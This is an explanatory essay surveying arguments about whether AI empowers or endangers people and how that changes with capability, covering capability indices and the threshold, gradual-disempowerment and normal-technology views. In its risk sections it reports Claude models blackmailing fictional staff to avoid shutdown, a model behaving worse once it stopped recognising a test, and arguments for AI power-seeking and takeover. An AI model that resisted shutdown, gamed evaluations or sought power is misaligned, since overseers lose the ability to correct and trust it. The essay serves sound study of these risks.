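# Does AI empower or endanger people, and does the answer change as AI grows more capable?

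## The question, the three positions and what "more capable" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming or planning. Most of the present debate concerns large language models. Developers first train these models to predict huge amounts of text, then train them, largely by trial and reward, to solve problems and act as assistants. People use them to learn languages, draft letters and write software, but also to write scams and break into computers. So it is an open question whether AI on balance gives people more control over their lives or puts them in danger, and whether the answer changes as AI becomes more capable. Some people might welcome a program that drafts letters but fear one that could run a government ministry. Others might judge either program by who runs it and under what rules.

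### What "empower" can mean

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, defines human agency as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". Empowerment is then an increase in what people can bring about by their own choice, alone or together. Disempowerment is a loss of that ability, whether by one person in one situation or by humanity as a whole. This ability is not a single quantity that goes up or down.

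A hypothetical clerk in a town's housing office answers letters from tenants. With an AI assistant, she drafts forty replies a day instead of fifteen, some in languages she doesn't speak. What she can do with AI has increased. A year later the system fails for a week, and a refusal citing the right regulation, which she once wrote from memory, takes her most of a morning. Her unassisted performance, meaning how well she does after losing the AI she has been using, has declined. The clerks also used to argue at a weekly meeting about how strictly to read the hardship rule. Now the supplier's engineers have fixed one reading in the assistant's settings without involving the clerks or the town council, so people collectively have less say over the institution.

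Suppose the assistant showed the clerk the regulation and commented on her draft instead of writing it for her. She would answer fewer letters than if it wrote them, but she would get better at writing them without it. Or suppose the tenants also got assistants, wrote better complaints, and won a change to the hardship rule through their association. The tenants would have more collective say, while the clerk's own skill would keep declining. Researchers can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the clerk depending on whether they time her with the assistant on or off.

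Uplift is the usual term for what access to an AI system adds to a person's success at a task. The term also covers harmful tasks, so the same assistant may give uplift to the clerk and to a forger of eviction notices.

Researchers who study learning by trial and reward also use "empowerment" for a technical quantity, called formal empowerment here to distinguish it. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future states of its environment, which is roughly how much the agent's choices affect what happens next. An agent with four buttons can have up to two bits of it (the base-2 logarithm of four) if each button opens a different door, but none if they all open the same door. The measure counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not anybody wants them. It also leaves out whose judgement picks the button, which matters most in the clerk's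 case.

### What capability is, and what it is not

An AI system's capability level is how well, how broadly and with how little supervision it can do tasks, compared with people and with earlier systems. A system can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. A chess program plays better than any human but has no breadth. A letter-writing assistant has breadth, but little autonomy if a person must prompt it for every draft. An AI agent has more autonomy because it carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Tool AI is AI that its builders design to stay under a person's direction and not to act as an independent, general replacement for people, though it can still be extremely skilled.

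Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, offers a demanding definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Besides these criteria of skill, breadth and autonomy, his definition includes every interface available to a person working at a computer, and enough hardware to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A single copy of the same model with no internet connection would be just as capable but would have far less effect on the world.

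Reliability, another separate matter, is how consistently a system does what it is able to do. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without an error only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. One of their examples of flawed testing is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

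Giving an AI model access to tools increases what it can do, even if the model itself is unchanged. An assistant that only returns text cannot send a wrong letter. OpenAI advertises that its GPT-6 Astra model can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. In the housing office, such a model could alter a tenant's file directly.

A system's power in the world also depends on what people let it decide. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods with small sets of hand-picked inputs. These programs have considerable power over the people they score, even though they have almost no capability by current standards.

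A more capable assistant does not automatically leave more to its user's judgement. Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 language models on six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. They found low to moderate support for users' agency, which did not rise consistently with capability. Language models simulated the users and graded the answers, so the study measured how assistants reply but not how relying on them affects people.

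### Putting models on one scale

Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Once every new model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer rank them, and scores on last year's test can't be compared with scores on this year's. The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address these problems. It combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using the results of models that have taken several of the tests to estimate how hard each test is.

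The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI sets it out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. A model at 174, the current record, should get about 91% and more than 99%, so this version of ARC-AGI is now of little use for distinguishing the leading models. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a range of plausible values as well as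 a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original approach, which was also designed to detect sudden accelerations in progress.

| Model | Developer | ECI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 (fixed point) | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 (fixed point) | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | Bogaart and colleagues |

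The latest figures come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who note that Fable 5.2 landed above the trend of the preceding two years and add that this is only one data point. It now shares the top of the index with OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch AI set two models at 130 and 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. In principle, equal steps should be equally impressive, but other things people care about need not rise in equal steps. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" reported by METR, an evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. If that ratio had held,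 the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would mean tasks nearly thirty times as long, but it would be reckless to rely on that figure.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A single number also hides differences between skills. When GPT-6 Astra first appeared, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166 overall (Epoch's later figure is 169), 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. The older Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher in software, at 167. Epoch AI separately found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other work. Developers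 can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. And exam-like tests may miss what matters in a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this reveals very little about its ability to practise law.

Companies and lawmakers sometimes use other measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A compute threshold triggers legal requirements based on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. Both are easier to write into a rule than "capable", but they are less direct measures of what the finished system can do.

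### Disruption and catastrophe

Disruption is serious harm or upheaval from which a society can recover. Catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The stock-market Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, was a disruption because prices recovered, and regulators brought in circuit breakers that halt trading. The size of an event doesn't by itself determine which category it belongs to. If millions of people lost their jobs, a society could still recover over years by finding them new ones or sharing out the gains. It would be a catastrophe if a ruler used AI to make himself impossible to remove, even if few people died when he took power.

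Recovering from a harm requires someone who can repair it. Regulators were able to introduce the circuit breakers because they understood roughly what had happened and had the authority to act. If they had lost that skill or authority, the same crash would have been harder to put right. A series of recoverable harms could therefore weaken people's ability to recover, and the positions below differ partly on whether AI is likely to cause this.

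### The three positions

People who hold the threshold view think that weaker AI causes disruption but that catastrophe becomes a real risk only above some level of capability. Amodei names "powerful AI" as the level that raises concern for civilisation, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, favours tool AI over autonomous general systems. Many who hold this view worry especially about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same, because it could quickly take AI past the dangerous level. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

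On the gradual view, people can lose control even if AI never crosses any single dangerous level. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual" disempowerment, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the risk "accumulative". People hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer easily take the decisions back. The housing office is a small case of this, and the worry is what happens when thousands of offices, firms and ministries do the same. Quite simple systems may be enough to start the process. Sturgeon and colleagues point to social media feeds, which already lead people to scroll for longer than they meant to.

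Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the use-dependent view, which says that whether AI empowers or endangers people depends more on how they use, design and govern it than on how capable it is. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they compare it to electricity and the internet, which had large effects over decades. They think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from how it is deployed, and they expect it to cause problems similar to those of earlier technologies, including inequality.

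A person can hold parts of more than one of these positions, for instance by expecting a threshold for weapons and a slow loss of people's influence in politics. But the positions lead to different expectations. If the threshold view is right, a good record with weak models is little evidence that strong ones will be safe. If the gradual view is right, people's performance without AI should fall and their collective say should shrink, even while they get more done with AI. If use matters most, the same model should help people under one design and harm them under another.

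### AI in December 2026

The best public models can now work for long stretches on their own. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics but is no great improvement for everyday household uses. Bogaart and colleagues describe a closed test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each. Developers increasingly use AI to build its next version, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They also hold stronger models than they sell. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) points to an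 internal Anthropic model that scores 186.3 on a scale, different from Epoch's, where Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. Yet when Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of the ECI. Experiments run before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 used models some 24 points or more below Fable 5.2, so their results, good or bad, describe those weaker models.

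## Arguments that danger grows with capability

Five arguments link AI's danger to its capability. In some, terrible harm is possible only above a certain level of capability. In others, weak systems can begin to cause harm, and stronger ones make it worse. Writing each argument as numbered premises makes it easier to tell which kind it is, because readers can check which premises would still be true of a much weaker system.

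### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which came out in January 2026, Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a major state on security when 50 million people suddenly appear somewhere in the world. Each is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they can take ten mental steps in the time anyone else takes one. They stand for "powerful AI", the level at which he starts to worry about civilisation as a whole. His argument, much compressed, is:

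1. Developers may well build powerful AI within a few years.
2. A population with that much ability and speed could overpower everyone else, or let whoever directs it do so.
3. Nobody can yet be sure what goals such systems will act on, or who will direct them.
4. So powerful AI puts civilisation at risk unless people build defences.

Capability matters to this argument because of premise 2. Premise 3 is already true of much weaker systems. In an experiment, Anthropic's researchers told the company's Claude models that they were about to be shut down, and the models sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown. That laboratory result is worrying even in a weak system, but the same fault would threaten everyone in a system capable enough to make premise 2 true.

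Amodei lists five risks: AI systems acting on their own against people, individuals using AI for mass destruction, governments or companies using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. These risks don't all begin at the same level of capability. Among the destructive uses, biological weapons worry him most. Few people have both the skill and the desire to make a plague, since those with the skill have usually spent years in training and have a lot to lose. An assistant that could coach an angry amateur through months of laboratory work would remove that protection. According to Anthropic's own measurements, by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Those models were far less capable than the "country of geniuses" Amodei describes, so this risk starts well below that level.

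Amodei's economic worry depends more on the breadth of AI's abilities than on its brilliance. When machines did 90% of the work on a farm, farmers could concentrate on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. When machines did nearly all the farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei doubts that they could move again, because an AI with a person's general mental abilities would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He fears that this could also do lasting damage to democracy, which depends on the economy needing the population as a whole.

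The first of the five, AI acting on its own, best fits the idea of a threshold. He argues that hidden faults from training become more likely to matter as systems go from weaker than people to stronger, because the range of things they can do then expands sharply and comes to include hiding what they are doing.

Amodei argues that well-behaved AI systems may not keep the others in check, because companies train their models in similar ways, sometimes from the same few base models, so the faults may be shared. He also argues that testing may miss a dangerous model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and when researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it would treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. But if good behaviour under test counts for little, testing can't do much to refute the argument either, and its supporters have to say what would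 reassure them. Amodei's main answer is interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is computing directly from its internals.

He doesn't think disaster is inevitable, or even likely, and says the odds are good if people act. His argument requires only a real chance that something goes wrong at a level where mistakes can't be undone.

### When a tool stops being a tool

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, splits capability into three properties: autonomy, generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A driverless car, for example, has a good deal of autonomy but very little breadth. His argument runs roughly as follows:

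1. A system that is low on at least one of the three leaves a gap for a person to fill, so people can keep it as a tool.
2. A system that matches or exceeds the best people on all three leaves no gap, and can replace people altogether.
3. People cannot meaningfully control a system that is much faster and more capable than they are.
4. Companies and states that are racing each other will still hand such systems more and more to do.
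5. So power will pass from people to the systems.

Capability matters in premise 2 as a combination of properties, and in premise 3 as a difference between the system and its overseers. This is an unusual threshold view because the danger begins only where three properties combine, so a builder can push two of them very far and stay on the safe side. When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, he judged that autonomy was lagging behind the other two. Agents can now work alone for long stretches, so that lag protects people less than it did.

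The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which he defends in a later essay, *Control Inversion*. It defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. To show how people could lose these abilities, he describes a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than he does. By the end of his week, his staff have done about a year of work, and any instruction he gave on Monday is out of date because the company has since grown and changed what it does. He can read only a tiny share of what they write and must trust summaries by the people he is supposed to be supervising, so he can end up as a figurehead even if nobody rebels.

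*Control Inversion* gives three arguments for premise 3. The first is that control is a contest, which the slower and less capable side will lose. The second is that even a perfectly loyal system would be too fast and complex for people to meaningfully direct. The third is that commercial and military competition keeps undermining whatever controls people set up. Aguirre concludes that such AI would "absorb" power instead of granting it to its owner the way a tool does. On his account, the first company or country to build a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would not possess it for long, if at all, so the race to build it would be self-defeating.

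The argument from loyalty is the most interesting of the three because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong inside the AI. It also seems the easiest to resist. People accept much less than five-part control over plenty of things that matter to them. A stock exchange's circuit breaker stops trading that runs far too fast for any regulator to follow, and nobody needs to understand the individual trades for it to work. A few well-chosen limits might likewise be enough for a loyal AI. They might fail against a system that was looking for ways around them, but then the argument is back to a contest, and needs some reason to expect one. Aguirre also accepts that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers built formally verified systems with extreme care and extended them gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies work now.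 (His proposed limits on computing come up later, among the measures for restraining the most capable AI.)

### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The usual reason for expecting a contest is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful. Suppose a company has one AI agent looking for a better battery and another cutting the company's travel costs. Both would get further with more computing time, more money and wider access to the company's accounts. Neither can finish if somebody switches it off, so both would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without any fear of death.

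1. An agent picks its actions by how well they serve some goal over a long period.
2. For most goals, it helps to have more resources, keep more options open and go on running.
3. Some ways of getting these come at people's expense, and nothing in the agent's goals weighs heavily enough against them.
4. The agent is able to find such a plan and has a realistic chance of carrying it out.
5. So the agent will seek power and resist shutdown.

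A toy calculation supports premise 2. Suppose an agent can reach one of four end states, one of which is being switched off. If the agent's goal ranks the four at random, being switched off ranks first a quarter of the time, so three quarters of possible goals give the agent a reason to stay on. With a hundred end states, 99% would. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that these results hold for the best possible policies in certain mathematical models, and do not establish that training produces such policies. Developers also don't pick goals at random, and they try hard to produce models that accept being switched off.

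Capability enters mainly at premise 4. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the preconditions for a rational attempt at takeover. The system must be the right kind of agent, with the right kind of goals, and its circumstances must make the attempt worthwhile. In particular, the attempt must have at least some realistic chance of success from the AI's own point of view. A little algebra shows what that involves. Let the agent's goal give a value of S to a successful takeover, F to a failed one and C to simply carrying on with its work. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worthwhile only when

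p > (C − F) / (S − F)

If success is worth 100 (S) and failure 0 (F), an agent whose goal is 90% satisfied by ordinary work (C = 90) should try only if its chance of winning, p, is above 90%. An agent that gets almost nothing from ordinary work (C = 5) should try if p is above 5%. Greater capability raises p, but the level p has to reach depends on the agent's goals and how well it can satisfy them by cooperating. Developers have some influence over both. The argument therefore implies a threshold, but two equally capable systems could have very different ones.

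The economics paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models the same problem as a struggle over property, in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker agents hold. Someone who switches on an AI loses everything if the AI is stronger than its owner and its goal requires more resources than the owner and everyone weaker hold combined. An off switch doesn't straightforwardly solve this, because it gives the AI a reason to take the switch away. However, an AI that must build a more powerful AI to gain strength faces the same control problem as its owner did and may decide against it, which is the self-regulation in the title.

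Amodei disputes premise 1. He says the classic argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal in a clean, calculating way, whereas his company's researchers find a messier mixture of human-like motives and characters picked up from human writing. He thinks people who don't build these systems underestimate how often a neat story about AI behaviour turns out to be false. But he accepts a weaker version of the premise, in which developers train agents to stay on course through longer and longer tasks, and some of the strange behaviour that training produces will be persistent and destructive, whether or not it comes from a calculation about power. This version is more believable, but it makes the danger much harder to predict, because almost any quirk could cause it.

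### When institutions stop needing people

All three arguments so far involve AI that is extremely capable, and two of them involve AI that acts against its makers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither to get started. They begin from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and ask why. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other reason, which they think may be more important, is that the systems can't run without people. The six claims in their paper come to this:

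1. Economies, states and cultures produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees it.
2. They do so partly because people steer them and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, the dependence shrinks, and the steering weakens with it.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
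5. Losses in one system spread to the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and will have no way back.

The argument depends on capability through premise 3, which applies one task at a time. An AI satisfies the premise for a task if it does the work better or more cheaply than the person now doing it, so even a mediocre system can satisfy it if it costs little enough.

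In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. So people do most of the producing and buying, and firms that ignore what they want tend to lose money. If AI does the work, the money that paid for labour goes elsewhere by default. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as people work alongside AI, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. This makes the argument hard to check against employment figures, which could look healthy for much of the transition.

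States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income. Governments that don't have to tax their citizens can more easily ignore them, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might be in the same position, and it would also need fewer people to carry out its orders. If the council in the housing office example decided to evict tenants on a technicality, a clerk who thought this was wrong could work slowly, tell a newspaper or resign. The assistant would write the eviction letters promptly unless its developer had trained it to refuse, in which case the decision would be the developer's.

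Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas and customs used to spread only through people, which limited how harmful they could become, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on material themselves. An early and fairly harmless case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

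The economy, the state and culture can check one another, as when a government regulates an industry. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can also spread from one to another through the same connections. Companies that have replaced their workers have both more money and a stronger reason to lobby against laws that would protect jobs. If the government supports the unemployed with taxes on AI, people have enough to live on, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If people respond by demanding more democracy, the outcome depends on public opinion, which AI companions and AI-written media may by then be shaping. Each remedy relies more heavily on another system that is itself under pressure.

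This is hard to fit into a division between weak AI that causes disruption and strong AI that causes catastrophe. If the argument is right, the process can begin with systems that are merely cheap and adequate, and many of the steps benefit somebody. But people gradually lose the ability to reverse course, and that ability was what separated disruption from catastrophe. The last and worst stages would still require very capable AI, because people keep some bargaining power as long as they can do valuable work that machines can't.

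The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on his blog *Marginal Revolution*, found the paper clever but unconvincing. He asked when humans were ever in control. He also saw no reason why AI's future should not be decentralised, with checks and balances and plenty of human ownership. He pointed out that any individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies very rarely unite to strip ordinary individuals of what they have.

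The first of these points is slightly off target, because the argument doesn't require that people ever controlled the systems, only that the systems had to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. The point about the individual is stronger. Pensioners mostly do no paid work, and democracies look after them rather well. One possible reply is that pensioners are safe because the working majority expects to grow old under the same rules, and that majority would no longer exist. Norway is a better case for Cowen. It found oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy, presumably because its institutions were already strong. If so, a country that strengthens its institutions first could avoid the rentier pattern. On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power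 to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed comfortable for generations, however, which looks like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but decide less and less. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain food and land, needs further argument.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) separately criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their place in society. This assumption is fairly questioned, because chip factories and data centres need customers, investors, stable politics and a reliable electricity supply, and a society in which most people were losing their incomes might not provide them. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that firms run by AI would buy from one another, so demand would continue without consumers. But this answer assumes that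 the automated part of the economy can already sustain itself, so the argument again depends on considerable AI capability.

Unlike a rational takeover, this danger doesn't require an AI to plan anything, have a chance of winning, or even have goals of its own. The argument is therefore more robust than instrumental convergence in one respect, because it would still hold if models were trained to be perfectly obedient.

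### Several crises at once

Gradual disempowerment is a smooth process, but a related argument concerns shocks. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales has applied to AI the idea of a polycrisis, in which several crises interact and do more harm together than separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a similar account under the heading of gradual loss of control, in which lesser disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

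1. AI causes or worsens several disruptions within a short time, such as job losses, cyberattacks and floods of false information.
2. Dealing with each one uses up money, skilled people and public trust, which societies also need for dealing with the others.
3. Some of the disruptions make others worse.
4. A further shock that the society could once have absorbed is then too much for it.

Crises can leave more lasting damage when they come close together, even if no single crisis is larger. Suppose a country can repair four units of damage a year, and three crises each cause six. If they come two years apart, the country repairs the damage from each one before the next arrives, but if all three come in the same year, fourteen units remain at the end of it. If unrepaired damage also reduces the capacity for repair, as when a communications failure slows down the engineers fixing the power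 grid, the backlog may grow instead of shrinking.

Capability bears only on premise 1, and only loosely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the competence of the AI systems on this pathway as variable, the harm as unintentional, and the cause as many agents interacting. Better AI could cause bigger disruptions, or more of them in a shorter time, but weak AI in enough places might do the same. Better AI could also offset some of the harm by helping with repairs. The paper places much of the remedy in managing how AI enters society and meeting people's basic needs, rather than in the technology itself.

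The years from 1914 to 1945 are mixed evidence for this argument. War, influenza, economic collapse and another war came close together, some of them made others more likely, and tens of millions of people died. Compounding crises can therefore be catastrophic in terms of deaths. But most of the countries involved had rebuilt within a generation. A polycrisis would lead to a permanent loss of human control only if something prevented recovery this time. The most plausible reason comes from gradual disempowerment, in which the people and institutions that used to do the rebuilding would have lost the skill or the authority to do it.

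### Capability needs a way to act

Sienicki and Sienicki trace the routes by which AI could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and identify the barriers that would have to fail. They argue that very high intelligence alone does not make a system an existential danger, but that a system could be highly consequential without surpassing people at everything. They don't claim that today's systems could end civilisation.

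For an AI acting on its own, they look at five properties of the system as people have actually set it up:

- capability at the relevant tasks
- autonomy, or how far it can act without approval
- access to tools, accounts, infrastructure or people who act on its advice
- persistence over time
- strategic competence, meaning the ability to anticipate opposition and adapt to it

The properties that Sienicki and Sienicki link to danger also include how far an AI's behaviour departs from what its makers intended and how weak the surrounding safeguards are. They say the properties are not a checklist, so intelligence can endanger people even without autonomy and access. Their sketch of misuse, for example, leaves out autonomy and persistence because the person misusing the AI supplies both. A single bad recommendation can also do great harm if someone in charge of something important follows it.

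This puts the threshold view under some strain, though it doesn't sink it. Sienicki and Sienicki use an S-shaped curve, of the same family as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to illustrate how danger could rise steeply without any sudden jump in capability. They give no values for its coefficients, so the following numbers are invented. Let capability C and access X each run from 0 to 1, and let the danger score be

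1 / (1 + e^(8 − 4C − 8CX))

With full access (X = 1), the score passes one half when C reaches about 0.67 and is 0.98 at C = 1. With no access (X = 0), it never exceeds 0.02, however capable the system is. Anyone who looked only at isolated systems would therefore miss the capability threshold that is clear in well-connected ones. Zero access is hard to achieve in practice, since a system that can only produce text still has access to whoever reads it.

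The threshold view also tends to leave out the chance of a permanent loss without a civilisation-wide disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the chance of permanent loss into two parts. The first is the chance of such a disaster multiplied by the chance that humanity fails to come through it with its survival, capacity to rebuild and influence intact. The second is the chance of a permanent loss with no such disaster, which includes gradual disempowerment. With invented figures again, a 10% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of failing to come through it intact give a 1% chance of permanent loss. If gradual disempowerment adds another 2%, someone who guards only against a sudden disaster is addressing only the smaller part of the risk. Nobody has reliable values for these probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't offer any.

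People who argue that danger grows with capability also compare what AI systems can do with what the people responsible for them can evaluate, monitor and stop. If capability grows faster than oversight, the gap widens, even when progress is smooth. They add that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and that a system can be badly controlled even when capability is not growing.

The threshold that Amodei and Aguirre describe therefore depends on the system and its setting more than on the model. Amodei's definition of powerful AI partly reflects this, since it covers access and hardware as well as skill, and Aguirre's includes autonomy. The threshold is still real, but testing the model by itself can't locate it, because an operator can widen a system's permissions at any time after its release.

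## Arguments that AI can strengthen human agency

If the danger from an AI system depends partly on what its operators let it do, people can influence that danger however capable the system becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor build on this possibility in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They split the usual fear about AI into two steps, first that more capable systems acquire more power, and then that systems with enough power escape human control. Much safety research assumes that systems will gain this power and tries to ensure that they act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from acquiring it. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but think people can keep most of the power for themselves.

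### People gain power through tools

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They argue that AI is another tool, so better AI should make its users more powerful. They conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described a race between people working with AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can win if they don't let AI systems act alone in ways that threaten human control.

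Chess is an awkward case for the claim that AI can strengthen human agency, because a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, and think few real tasks resemble chess. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. In other areas, they think chance limits how well anyone can do. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

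Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control is less demanding than Aguirre's five-part definition. They prefer methods that engineers already use for other complex systems. A system gets only the access its task requires, its actions are reversible where possible, and a monitor calls in a person when something unusual happens. In the housing office, the assistant might be able to read tenants' files but not change them, and its letters might wait an hour before going out. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

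### The slow path from method to institution

People often use "AI progress" to refer to several different steps. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and eventually reorganise themselves to get the full benefit. A new method can appear quickly, but the other steps take longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole process will take decades.

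Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry.

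Adoption has its own delays. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate today's agents, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between having a tool and relying on it. In the main historical example, electricity, motors did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Productivity rose, and workers gained autonomy, when factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised people.

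Delay matters for human agency because it gives people time to make decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) emphasise deployment, and so conclude that individuals, organisations and governments can shape AI's effects at many points. They also warn that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. AI companions, and the delusions that some users developed with flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. They therefore advise governments to build resilience instead of relying on prediction.

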